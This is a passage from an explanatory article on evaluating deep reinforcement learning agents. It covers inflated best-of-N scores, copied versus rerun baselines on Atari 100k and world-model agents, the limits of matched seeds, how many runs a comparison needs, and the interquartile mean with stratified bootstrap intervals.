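| 10 | 1.54 | 0.227 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.243 |

With ten evaluations, the agent appears to score about 0.23, roughly 50% above its true level, even though it has learned nothing more. CURL's scores averaged 20 runs and DER's only five, but averaging more runs only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

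The rule also favours erratic agents. A steady agent with a true score of 0.17 and noise of 0.02 has an expected maximum of about 0.20 over ten evaluations, so it ranks below the weaker but noisier agent in the table.

The figure of 1.54 is idealised. Early evaluations test a half-trained agent and rarely produce the maximum. Evaluations of the same run are also correlated, because a run that starts badly often stays bad. If half of the variance is common to all ten evaluations, the bias falls to 1.54 × √0.5, or about 1.09 standard deviations, and the agent in the table would appear to score 0.20. The size of CURL's own bias depends on details the formula omits. The direct evidence for this kind of bias comes from rescoring DER.

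One defence of reporting the maximum is that a user could reasonably save the best snapshot of the agent and deploy it. The user would need to pick the snapshot with one set of test episodes and score it on fresh ones, because its score on the episodes used to pick it is biased upward. In response to a similar argument about whole runs, Agarwal and colleagues point out that training an agent N times and keeping the best result is a different algorithm, which uses N times as much data, and that a single maximum is only one run of that algorithm. The gain of SUNRISE, a 2021 agent, over DER came largely from reporting the best score of eight hyperparameter settings for each game.

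### Random actions and other scoring choices

Non-standard scoring can also work against a new method. DrQ, an agent from Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus that trains on randomly shifted images, took a random action 5% of the time during testing, while the standard rate is 0.1%. An Atari agent makes about 15 decisions per second, so DrQ made a random move roughly every 1.3 seconds instead of every 67 seconds, which is a real handicap in a game where one wrong move loses a life.

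Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested a second version, DrQ(ε), with the usual settings. It also explores less during training, because its rate of random actions falls to 1% instead of 10%. Since the two versions differ in both training and scoring, a gap between them does not isolate the effect of the test rule. A later researcher who copies DrQ's original score gets a baseline with an unusual handicap.

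SimPLe's score depends on how its policy picks actions during testing. The policy gives each action a probability, and Kaiser and colleagues sharpened these probabilities with a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely actions even likelier. They found that this value worked best in most cases and that always taking the most probable action often did worse. A researcher who retrained SimPLe perfectly but tested it with the most probable action would probably get a lower score and might blame the training.

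### One name, several programs

Two programs that share an algorithm's name can differ in ways that affect the score. Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with a tuned version of Dopamine's Rainbow, which, like OTRainbow, had only three of the original Rainbow's six additions to DQN. DER has all six. Agarwal and colleagues later added a full Rainbow to Dopamine, so "Dopamine's Rainbow" can now mean either agent.

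A copied score would also hide a problem with how the same baseline was tuned. According to one version of the SimPLe paper, Kaiser and colleagues tuned Rainbow for a budget of a million interactions but compared it with SimPLe at 100,000. This helps explain why a carefully tuned baseline was so weak in that comparison.

DER has changed from one paper to another. It had no public code for Atari 100k, so Agarwal and colleagues rewrote it in Dopamine. They used 10-step returns instead of 20 to match DrQ and another agent, SPR. That change is probably harmless, judging by van Hasselt and colleagues' ablation of return length. But the reported scores differ too. Van Hasselt and colleagues list 9,600 for DER on Road Runner, while the copied score in the BarlowRL comparison is 11,843.

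Papers can differ in their game settings as well as their agents. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DER with each lost life counted as the end of an episode, which teaches the agent that no reward follows a lost life and so encourages it to stay alive. Dopamine leaves this option off by default, so unless Kielak turned it on, OTRainbow was trained without that signal.

Evaluations can also differ in whether they use "sticky actions", an option that makes the emulator sometimes ignore the agent's new action and repeat the last one. This prevents the agent from succeeding by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Kaiser and colleagues retrained SimPLe with sticky actions and found very similar results on most games, but this does not show that other agents are equally insensitive to this setting.

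In 2018 Henderson, Islam and colleagues compared public implementations of TRPO and DDPG on simulated robot tasks. Implementations of the same algorithm produced very different learning curves, often because of details that the papers had not mentioned. The team recommended that researchers release their code and check that their baselines match the performance of the original authors' code.

### Published and rerun scores for recent world models

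Copied scores are still common. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) introduced TWISTER, an agent that trains inside a learned world model, as SimPLe does. The paper's main table lists TWISTER's average over five runs alongside scores for six earlier agents. The SimPLe and STORM scores match the published figures, including 617 for SimPLe on Alien. TWISTER's mean human-normalised score is 162%, compared with 112% for DreamerV3, the best-known agent of this kind.

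DreamerV3's published scores are as unstable as SimPLe's. Burchi and Timofte give it 959 on Alien, 18 on Pong and 7,600 on Up N Down. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* lists published scores of 1,118, −4 and 46,910 for the same games. Both papers cite the same 2023 preprint, and its scores most likely changed between versions, as SimPLe's did. The second set of scores gives DreamerV3 a mean of 125%, which would cut TWISTER's lead from 50 percentage points to 37.

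Burchi and Timofte also provide better evidence, which does not depend on published scores. TWISTER's new idea is an extra training objective that makes the world model predict what the screen will look like up to ten steps ahead. When they ran the agent without it in the same code, the mean fell from 162% to 112%. This ablation isolates the objective's contribution, which the comparison with DreamerV3 cannot do.

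*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* gives an unusual chance to compare published scores with reruns, because it had to retrain the agents for its main purpose of testing the world models separately. Four of the agents played all 26 games. The table gives mean human-normalised scores, calculated from the per-game results, and the time each rerun took on one graphics card.

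| Agent | Mean from published scores | Mean from rerun | Hours per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 125% | 81% | 4–4.5 |
| STORM | 127% | 103% | 5–5.5 |
| TWISTER | 162% | 141% | 10–11 |
| Simulus | 165% | 173% | 23–25 |

The four agents rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Simulus and TWISTER are almost level on published scores and 32 points apart on the reruns. Three agents scored between 21 and 44 points lower on the reruns than in their published results, a drop about the size of the improvements reported for new methods in this area.

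This does not show that the published scores were inflated, because each rerun is a single training run per game, and single runs vary widely. TWISTER's rerun scored 1,817 on Gopher, where its published score is 22,234, but 43,675 on Up N Down, where its published score is 7,068. On Freeway the rerun scored 0, and the published average is 32. The ± figures beside the rerun scores give the spread over 20 test episodes played by one trained agent, not the variation between training runs.

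The test rules may also explain part of the gap, and the paper warns that the published scores may come from different protocols. The reruns mostly used deterministic action selection, but the agents sampled actions from their policy on Breakout, and Simulus began every game except Pong after a random number of idle actions.

Whether a rerun appears to match a published score can depend on which published score it is compared with. On Pong, a rerun of DreamerV3 scored −5.5, close to the −4 listed as its published result but far below the 18 in Burchi and Timofte's table.

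### The same weights at 84% and 14%

Retraining changes many things at once, so it is hard to say why a rerun's score differs from the published one. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) isolated the effect of the protocol by testing LeWorldModel with weights that the original researchers had already trained. LeWorldModel is a world model that predicts how a compressed description of the image changes with each action. A planner uses these predictions to search for actions that lead to a goal. In the test environment, TwoRoom, a dot must move between two rooms through one door. The original paper reports success on about 87% of goals there.

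The configuration file in the code repository places the goal 25 frames ahead and allows 50 steps, but the paper's appendix places it 100 frames ahead and allows 150 steps. When Singh ran the released weights under both protocols, they reached 42 of 50 goals (84%) with the configuration file's settings and 7 of 50 (14%) with the appendix's. Random actions reached 9 of 50 on the episodes used for the configuration file test.

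Singh traced the failure of the second protocol to the data. The goals come from recorded episodes, which are at most 101 frames long, so a goal 100 frames after the start can come only from an episode that ran to this limit. Most episodes that did so had reached the limit because the policy that generated them failed to reach its own target. That policy had solved only 91 of the 6,056 eligible episodes. The goals in the appendix protocol are therefore mostly places where another agent happened to be when it ran out of time.

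The appendix might instead mean a goal at most 100 frames ahead, which would make all 10,000 episodes eligible. Singh did not test this reading. Whichever reading was intended, a researcher who followed the appendix literally and used the result as a baseline would make LeWorldModel look about six times worse than its published score, even when running the original weights.

The published description of training had similar gaps. Singh reimplemented it from the paper and the released configuration files, but the loss stopped improving within the first pass through the data. Four necessary conventions appeared only in the source code. The most important was that the model, which sees every fifth frame, receives all five actions taken between frames. Singh's version gave it only one. In TwoRoom the dot's movement depends on the sum of the five actions, so the model lacked information it needed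 to predict the movement. After Singh corrected all four conventions, the loss on held-out data fell to about one thirty-sixth of its previous value.

### What a rerun costs and how it can go wrong

The simplest argument for copying a published score is that rerunning a baseline can take a lot of computing time. At 4 to 4.5 hours per game, five runs of DreamerV3 on all 26 games would take more than three weeks on one graphics card. DIAMOND, a world-model agent that generates detailed images, needs about 145 to 150 hours per game, so one run on each of the 26 games would take over five months and five runs more than two years. For this reason, the 2026 reproductions covered DIAMOND only on Pong. DER takes much less time than DIAMOND. Agarwal and colleagues needed three to five hours per run for the agents they tested, so five runs of one such agent on all 26 games would take 16 to 27 days.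 A small group that must rerun six baselines may have no computing time left for its own method.

The other argument for copying is that a rerun can be worse than the original. Researchers who propose a method know it well and want it to score as high as possible. Those who rerun it as a baseline know it less well, and their own method looks better if the baseline scores poorly, so they have little reason to look for bugs that lower its score.

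Singh had no rival method to promote and still made several such mistakes:

- For three of the four training runs, the planning tests used a 32-pixel debugging copy of TwoRoom that looked almost identical to the real one. The results were below those of random actions, even though a separate test showed that the model could locate the dot almost perfectly.
- A network layer that behaves differently in training and testing inflated the measured validation loss by a factor of up to 300, so that runs appeared to fail when their training loss was steady or falling.
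- In the first test of the released weights, Singh supplied actions at the wrong scale and got a success rate of 46%. The program ran without errors and all the automatic checks passed.

The last mistake is the most instructive for baselines, because a 46% success rate is believable for a planning method. Singh became suspicious because the published figure was 87%, and then noticed that the planner was overshooting its goals, as it would if it underestimated how far each action moves the dot. If Singh had been comparing a new method with LeWorldModel and hadn't checked the result against the published figure, 46% could have gone into the results table as the baseline.

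### Checks before trusting a rerun

A rerun should begin by reproducing the published number in the original setting with the original evaluation rule, even if that rule is poor. To reproduce CURL's published scores, for example, a researcher would first take the maximum of ten evaluations, as Laskin and colleagues did. If the numbers agree, the implementation is probably sound, and the researcher can then score CURL and every other method at the end of training. If the researcher changed the code and the scoring rule at the same time, they couldn't tell which change affected the score.

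If the original researchers released trained weights, testing those first takes little compute and separates evaluation problems from training problems. Singh also checked the environment itself by placing the dot at recorded positions and confirming that the rendered images matched the recorded ones exactly. Comparing the trained agent with random actions also takes little compute, and a score no better than chance usually points to a fault in the setup.

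A rerun that agrees with the published score means little without a margin of error. Singh's 42 successes out of 50 are consistent with a true rate from about 72% to 92%. That range includes the published 87%, but it also includes 77%, the rate of a model 10 points worse. Singh's corrected model reached 47 of the same 50 goals, and even that did not establish a difference from the released weights. A check with one training run and 50 episodes can catch a broken baseline but not a slightly weakened one.

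Running the original researchers' code is usually safer than rewriting the method, because the code includes conventions that the paper leaves out. Agarwal and colleagues ran the original code for CURL, SPR and DrQ and rewrote only the agents without public code. But the baseline and the new method then run in different programs, which may differ in image processing and game settings. A controlled comparison needs both methods in one code base, which makes it more important to show that the baseline in that code base reaches its published score.

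When the rerun and published scores disagree, the paper should report both. If the rerun score is lower, the first thing to suspect is a fault in the new implementation, and beating only that score is weak evidence of progress. If the rerun score is higher, as with STORM on Pong (18.7 against a published 11.0), the published score would have been too easy to beat. Beating the higher score is much stronger evidence that a new method should rank above the baseline, provided both scores come from the same evaluation rule.

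## What do matched seeds control?

Once the baseline and the new method run in the same code, a researcher can give both the same seeds, so that run 1 of each starts from seed 1, run 2 from seed 2 and so on. In deep reinforcement learning, this usually gives the two methods the same luck for only a short time, so later differences between paired runs may not come from the methods alone. Matched seeds are still useful, mainly for bookkeeping and debugging, but they rarely make up for a small number of runs.

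### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of DQN that gives exactly the same result every time it runs on the same machine. To do this they had to find every source of randomness in training. They seeded the initial weights and used separate random number generators for exploration, replay sampling and the random idle actions at the start of each game. They also switched on an option in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, that makes the graphics processor (GPU) do its arithmetic repeatably.

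They then trained DQN on Breakout for 20 million steps in groups of five runs, letting one source of randomness vary in each group.

| What varied between the five runs | What can hold it fixed | Mean final score | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 146.7 | 0% |
| Initial network weights | Seed | 108.6 | 44% |
| Exploratory actions | Seed | 126.9 | 17% |
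| Transitions drawn from the replay buffer | Seed | 132.8 | 7% |
| Sticky actions in the game | Seed | 29.0 | 38% |
| Order of arithmetic on the GPU | Software switch | 126.5 | 12% |

Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the order of the rows is uncertain. The sticky-action group also played a harder version of the game, which explains its low mean. But each source alone was enough to spread the scores.

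A seed can control every row in the table except the GPU row. Computers round every sum to a limited number of digits, so the total of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. A GPU does many additions at once, and their order can change from run to run. In one test in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021), this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. The only way to control the effect is to turn it off, which slowed training by about 15% in their setup.

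Even a fully deterministic program reproduces its results only under the same conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic program on two computers with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions. The two learning curves overlapped at the start and then separated. Two laboratories that both report "seed 0" may therefore have had different training runs.

### Why two methods soon stop sharing their luck

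Two algorithms given the same seed can still start from different positions. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who adds an auxiliary loss to an agent in Puddle World, a small navigation task, and sets one global seed for the whole program. The new loss needs extra network weights, so the program draws more random numbers when it initialises the network. The generator is then at a different point in its sequence when the program picks a starting position. With seed 0, the agents with and without the new loss start in different places and receive very different rewards.

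Their remedy is to seed the agent and the environment separately, which gives both agents the same starting position. But the runs soon diverge in a game where the agent's actions determine what it sees next. Once the agents choose different actions, they see different images and store different transitions. The random numbers still match, but their effects differ. The replay generator may pick the 5,000th transition for both agents, but those transitions are no longer the same. The exploration generator may make both agents move left at the same moment, which could save one and kill the other.

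Nagarajan and colleagues call this growth of small differences the cascading effect. Summers and Dinneen showed how small the first difference can be, though in image classification rather than reinforcement learning. They changed one weight in a network by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows. After three passes through the training data, the accuracy of the original and altered networks differed by more than 10 percentage points. The two had similar accuracy by the end of training, but over many runs, changes of this size produced about as much variation as all the ordinary sources of randomness combined.

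Matching all but one source of randomness can remove very little noise, because the variances from different sources don't add up. If they did, and five sources contributed equally, matching four would remove 80% of the variance. Summers and Dinneen found that the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.21 and 0.25 percentage points when they varied only some of the sources, and 0.26 when they varied all of them.

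In the Breakout experiment, GPU noise caused less variation than different initial weights did. DQN's early actions were almost all random, so tiny numerical differences could not change them, and the runs that differed only in GPU noise had identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps. Two different algorithms begin to have different experiences once their networks start choosing actions.

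### What pairing would gain if the luck did carry over

Suppose a researcher runs methods A and B with n shared seeds and averages the n differences in score. If σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across runs, and ρ is the correlation between scores with the same seed, then

variance of the average difference = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) ÷ n

The last term in the brackets is twice the covariance, which measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. If a lucky seed helps both methods, subtracting one score from the other cancels the luck. Researchers who simulate factories and call centres have long used this idea, which they call "common random numbers". *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) describes the technique's purpose as comparing alternative systems under similar conditions.

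For example, if both methods have a standard deviation of 0.20 in human-normalised score and five runs each, the standard error of the difference (the square root of the variance above) is √((0.04 + 0.04) ÷ 5) = 0.126 at a correlation of 0. At a correlation of 0.5, it is √((0.08 − 0.04) ÷ 5) = 0.089.

| Correlation between same-seed scores | Standard error with five pairs | Unpaired runs per method for the same standard error |
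|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.139 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 0.126 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.120 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.089 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 50 |

The gain from pairing seeds is very large at high correlations and negligible at low ones. Sharma (2025) writes in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* that pairing loses no efficiency when the correlation is zero. This is true of the standard error, but with few runs, pairing can widen the confidence interval. A paired analysis of five seeds estimates the noise from only five differences, so a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, compared with 2.31 for an unpaired analysis of the same ten runs. With five seeds, the correlation has to exceed about 0.3 for a paired analysis to give a narrower interval.

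### How strongly same-seed scores are correlated

The most direct evidence on Atari comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who trained DER 100 times per game, then repeated the runs with the same 100 seeds for Python, NumPy and JAX, which supplied the random numbers. If the seeds had controlled all the randomness, each repeated run would have matched the original. They found that the correlation between the two sets was "quite small" and attributed this to GPU arithmetic.

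That experiment compared DER with itself, using the same network, loss and replay ratio in every run. In ordinary GPU training, two different algorithms with the same seed would probably share even less of their random variation, because their designs differ too, though the experiment did not measure this. With deterministic arithmetic, two runs of DER with the same seed would be identical, but a different algorithm would still soon see different data.

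Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) provide a second piece of evidence in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, which studies agents that control simulated robots from images. They chose five tasks with especially variable scores and trained pairs of runs that shared only their initial weights and first batch of randomly collected experience, the things two similar algorithms could most easily share. With ten pairs per task, the correlation between paired runs' scores was close to zero on every task. Ten pairs can't rule out a modest correlation on any one task, but a strong one would have shown up in at least some of the five.

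This result is compatible with the Breakout experiment, where different initial weights produced the widest spread among the groups without sticky actions. Changing only the initial weights is enough to change a run's outcome, but sharing them doesn't keep two runs similar if anything else differs.

Pairing worked very well in an experiment by Sharma, which simulated an economy of 100 households where a government learns a tax policy by reinforcement learning. The experiment compared governments that could and could not pay a universal basic income. Over 22 seeds, the correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's objective and the outcome measured. When the government aimed for both output and equality, the paired analysis estimated that basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.027 to 0.052. An unpaired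 analysis of the same runs gave an interval from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, so it couldn't show whether basic income raised or lowered inequality.

Sharma's explanation is that each seed leads the government towards one of a few tax regimes, and adding basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. If this is right, pairing helps when the seed has a lasting effect on the outcome and the change being tested is too small to disrupt that effect. The DER experiment suggests that seeds don't have this lasting effect on Atari agents. Sharma also warns that pairing is worse than using independent seeds when the paired results are negatively correlated.

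A researcher who is unsure can calculate the correlation from the paired scores, but five pairs are too few to estimate it reliably. Even if the true correlation is zero, the correlation in a sample of five will be above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 39% of the time.

### Where pairing does pay

Pairing is much more useful in testing than in training. Nagarajan and colleagues tested all their agents trained without sticky actions on the same 100 starting positions, so none of these agents got an easier set of games. They tested the sticky-action agents on 100 episodes with the same set of sticky-action seeds. The same approach suits a comparison of two trained agents, or of one agent under two test rules. In benchmarks with many generated levels, it means testing every method on the same levels. Pairing test episodes removes only the noise from testing, however. Bjorck and colleagues found that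 this noise was small compared with the differences between training runs, so identical test episodes don't reduce the number of runs needed to compare training methods.

Shared pretrained weights can also help. If a researcher continues training each of several pretrained networks with both methods, subtracting the two scores for each network cancels some of the difference in quality between networks. The benefit should be largest when the extra training is short, because the runs drift apart as training continues. Bjorck and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained image layers. The average standard deviation was 174 points on tasks scored from 0 to 1,000, hardly lower than the 181 without pretraining. However, they pretrained only part of the network and then trained for a million frames, and both choices make it harder for this kind of pairing to help.

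Patterson and colleagues recommend paired comparisons more generally. In one of their examples, Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, and a difficult starting position can hold back any algorithm that begins there. Their advice makes sense for small tasks like this one, where the environment's seed determines much of the difficulty. Pairing has little downside on Atari, but it may not reduce the number of runs needed.

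### Fixed seed lists and exact reruns

Matched seeds make it harder to report runs selectively, even by accident. If a paper commits to seeds 0 to 9 for every method, readers know that each method had ten runs and that nobody left out the bad ones. Henderson, Islam and colleagues noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) that it was not uncommon for papers to report only the best few of several runs. This inflates a score in the same way as CURL's best of ten evaluations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best five of ten runs average 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean, which adds about 0.15 when the standard deviation is 0.20.

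Seeds also help find bugs. A researcher who has added a new component can switch it off and check that the program reproduces the baseline's scores digit for digit. If it doesn't, some other part of the baseline has also changed, and the comparison is no longer controlled. This check needs deterministic arithmetic. It also needs separate random number generators, because otherwise the extra component may change the sequence of random numbers even when it has no other effect.

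One objection to a fixed list is that a few seeds can happen to favour one method, and small samples can indeed mislead. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two copies of the same code on a simulated running robot, with five seeds each, and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). Henderson and colleagues split ten runs of another algorithm, all with identical settings, into two groups of five and got p = 0.0016.

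For ordinary GPU training, though, the danger is probably having only five runs, not which seeds are on the list. If running DER twice with the same seeds gives scores that barely correlate, seed 3 can't reliably give DER high scores.

The objection is stronger when the implementation is deterministic, because a lucky seed gives the same high score every time. The fixed run in the Breakout experiment scored 146.7, higher than the average of every group in which something varied. If a researcher had used that run as the baseline, anyone who repeated it on the same machine would have got 146.7 again and might have taken this as confirmation. An exact rerun confirms that the code produces the reported score, but new seeds are needed to check whether that score is typical. For the same reason, a researcher who has used certain seeds to choose settings should use new ones for the final comparison.

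Nagarajan and colleagues argue for deterministic implementations mainly because they let others repeat an experiment exactly and investigate a surprising result. That is a good reason to make an implementation deterministic, but it doesn't justify running fewer seeds.

### How many runs one task needs

The number of runs depends on how large a gap the researcher wants to detect compared with the spread between runs. For two methods with the same standard deviation σ and unrelated scores, the usual approximation is

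runs per method ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ gap)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ ÷ gap)²

Here 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The table uses the standard deviation of 0.20 from the earlier example.

| True gap between the methods | Gap in standard deviations | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 252 |

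Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. The formula also assumes that σ is known, and estimating it raises the first two entries to 6 and 17. Five runs per method, a common choice, can reliably detect only a gap of about two standard deviations or more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to using reinforcement learning on pretrained models, gives the same calculation. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a gain of 5 percentage points needs 16 seeds per method. A gain of 2 points needs 99, and hardly anyone runs that many.

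Researchers usually estimate σ from a small pilot study, and Colas and colleagues show that this can lead them to plan too few runs. In their example, the formula gives 17 runs per method to detect a gap of 0.9 standard deviations, using a test for a gap in one direction only. A pilot of five runs can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, and the formula then gives only 7 runs. With 7 runs, the researcher would miss the gap about half the time. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

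The June 2026 study by Tanaka and Mahmood gives the best picture of the spread to expect. Besides the DQN and Rainbow runs on Atari, they trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, and two model-based algorithms, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, 100 times on each of the 48 tasks from the Control Suite. They measured spread as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentile of the runs, as a share of the task's score range. On the 21 Control Suite tasks where every algorithm had some success, the spread averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. On the five Atari games, it was 17% for DQN and 14% for Rainbow. In the supervised-learning experiments they ran for comparison, it was never more than 5%.

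On the five Atari games, the standard deviation averaged about 5 points for DQN and 4 for Rainbow on a scale from 0 to 100. Rainbow led by 34 points, so a handful of runs would reveal the gap. Detecting a 2-point improvement over Rainbow would take around 75 runs per game. These runs lasted 50 million steps, and the spread after 100,000 interactions may be quite different.

Tanaka and Mahmood also found that only about 32% of their PPO and SAC results were compatible with a normal distribution, which the formula assumes. Some of the rest were skewed, and others had two peaks, one for runs that learned and one for runs that failed. On the pendulum task where 30% of PPO's runs failed, five runs have a 17% chance of including no failures and a 16% chance of three or more, so two laboratories could train the same agent and publish very different averages.

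Rare failures are even easier to miss. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN's runs on Puddle World did very badly, so ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of them. They needed about 30 runs to estimate the average accurately. The interquartile mean for a single task would be more stable, but it would hide these failures, which may be what a user most needs to know about. Agarwal and colleagues found that the usual resampling method for confidence intervals needs at least 20 to 30 runs to be reliable for one Atari game, although whole-benchmark averages need fewer runs per game.

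The other way to need fewer runs is to make the agent less erratic. Bjorck and colleagues traced many failed runs to the network that chose the actions, whose outputs grew so large early in training that it almost stopped learning. They combined several fixes, including one that keeps the size of the network's last internal features constant. This cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by a factor of more than three and also raised the average score. The number of runs needed to detect a given gap is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a threefold cut reduces it by a factor of nine. But the baseline must get the same fixes as the new method, or the gain in stability will look like a benefit of the new idea.

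## How much reported progress survived a rerun with 100 runs per game?

It can take dozens of runs to separate two similar agents on a single game. Most claims on Atari 100k concern all 26 games together, and an average over the whole benchmark varies less between runs than a score on one game. To measure how much less, Agarwal and colleagues trained five published agents 100 times on every game. The largest reported gains remained, but the weaker agents ranked in a different order than published.

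### The rerun

The five agents were DER, OTRainbow, CURL, DrQ and SPR. SPR (Self-Predictive Representations), which Schwarzer and colleagues published in 2021, learns from rewards and also trains its network to predict its own internal description of future screens. Schwarzer also co-wrote the rerun study.

The team also ran DrQ(ε), the version of DrQ with standard random-action settings, bringing the total to six agents and 15,600 runs. Another 100 runs of DER per game raised that to 18,200. They estimate that the runs would take 2,400 to 3,600 days on one graphics card, or roughly seven to ten years.

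To see what a smaller study could have found, they randomly drew as many of the 100 runs per game as the original paper had used, computed the median score across games, and repeated this 100,000 times. The medians varied only because of which runs were drawn. The table gives the original number of runs per game and the approximate interquartile mean in the rerun.

| Agent | Runs per game in the original paper | Interquartile mean in the rerun |
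|---|---|---|
| CURL | 20 | about 0.11 |
| OTRainbow | 5 | about 0.11 |
| DER | 5 | about 0.18 |
| DrQ | 5 | about 0.28, for DrQ(ε) |
| SPR | 10 | about 0.34 |

The published medians were often far from what the team expected based on the rerun. *RLiable* (Agarwal and Castro, 2021), a plain-language account of the study, lists CURL, SPR and DrQ as overestimated and DER as underestimated. CURL's score was too high despite 20 runs per game because of its best-of-ten scoring rule.

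DER and OTRainbow swapped places in the rerun. Their original per-game scores give medians of about 16% for DER and 20% for OTRainbow, but Agarwal and colleagues conclude that DER may be the better agent. Luck in the original five runs is one likely reason for the change. Another is that the team had to rewrite both agents, which can raise or lower a score.

Five runs per game also left the gaps between stronger agents uncertain. The 95% interval for SPR's gain in median score over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18, so SPR could be clearly worse than DrQ or far better. For DrQ(ε) over DER, the interval was 0.01 to 0.21, which barely excludes zero.

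SPR's gain over DER did survive. The team write that it was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs but became so with more, and they warn that concluding "no improvement" from the smaller samples would have been wrong. The claim about 5 to 15 runs is puzzling, because the smaller gain from DER to DrQ(ε) was already distinguishable at five runs. They may have meant SPR's gain over DrQ(ε), since their plot of score differences pairs those two. Either way, SPR's interquartile mean is nearly twice DER's, a gap that chance cannot explain with 100 runs per game.

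On Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues found that a median needs 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believe are enough. They checked this by comparing SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Comparing medians reliably detected a 25% improvement with 25 runs per game, but a 10% improvement only with 100. Even without any increase, two sets of 100 runs of the same agent could differ by 20%.

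### Why the median across games misleads

To compute a benchmark median, a researcher averages the runs for each game, sorts the 26 averages and takes the midpoint of the 13th and 14th. The other 24 games matter only through their position in the order, so an agent could drop to zero on its 12 lowest-scoring games and keep the same median. Because the median depends on the exact scores of just two games, it also varies a lot from one set of runs to the next.

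A less obvious fault is that, with few runs, the median is biased (wrong on average) as well as noisy. Suppose a benchmark has three games. An agent always scores 0.3 on the first and 1.0 on the second. On the third, it learns in half of its runs, scoring 0.8, and fails in the other half, scoring 0. Its true average there is 0.4, so its true median across the three games is also 0.4. A study with one run per game would report a median of 0.3 if the agent fails on the third game and 0.8 if it learns, which averages to 0.55. Averaging many such studies would still give about 0.55, and only more runs within each study would bring the figure toward 0.4.

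SPR's median was also higher with 5 runs than with 100, by 0.03 on average, compared with its 0.08 lead over DrQ(ε). The bias differs in size and direction between agents, so subtracting one median from another does not cancel it.

A single very high score can distort the mean. When Agarwal and colleagues examined standard Atari results at 200 million frames, two agents had human-normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to the mean over 55 games.

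### The interquartile mean and its interval

The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Here are invented scores for one agent with three runs on each of four games:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
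| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| D | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.50 | 2.50 |

There are twelve scores, so the IQM drops the lowest three (0, 0 and 0.10) and the highest three (1.00, 2.00 and 4.50). The remaining six give

IQM = (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.60) ÷ 6 = 0.383

The median of the four game averages is 0.35 and the mean is 0.825. If the last run on game D had scored 45 instead of 4.50, the mean would rise to 4.2 and the IQM would stay the same. If the agent had also failed in its third run on game A, the median would stay at 0.35, but the IQM would fall from 0.383 to 0.35. The IQM is therefore less sensitive than the mean to an unusually high score, and it uses more of the data than the median does.

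It is also much less biased. SPR's expected median changed by 0.05 between 3 runs and 100, and its expected IQM changed by 0.006.

The choice of average can decide which agent ranks first. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists human-normalised scores for several world-model agents on Atari 100k. Among three of them, DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and REM (2024), a different agent ranks first under each average.

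| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | **1.459** | 0.373 | 0.641 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.150 | **0.575** | 0.521 |
| REM | 1.222 | 0.280 | **0.673** |

A researcher who chose which average to use after seeing these numbers could name any of the three as the best, which is a good reason to choose it beforehand.

An IQM from a few runs is still an estimate, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting it with a stratified bootstrap confidence interval. A bootstrap imitates repeating the experiment by drawing new samples from the scores already collected. "Stratified" means that it draws separately within each game, so every imitation experiment has the same games and the same number of runs per game as the real one. The procedure is:

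1. For each game, draw as many scores as there are runs, at random and with replacement, so the same score can come up twice.
2. Compute the IQM of the resulting set.
3. Repeat many times (the team used 50,000) and sort the results.
4. Report the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

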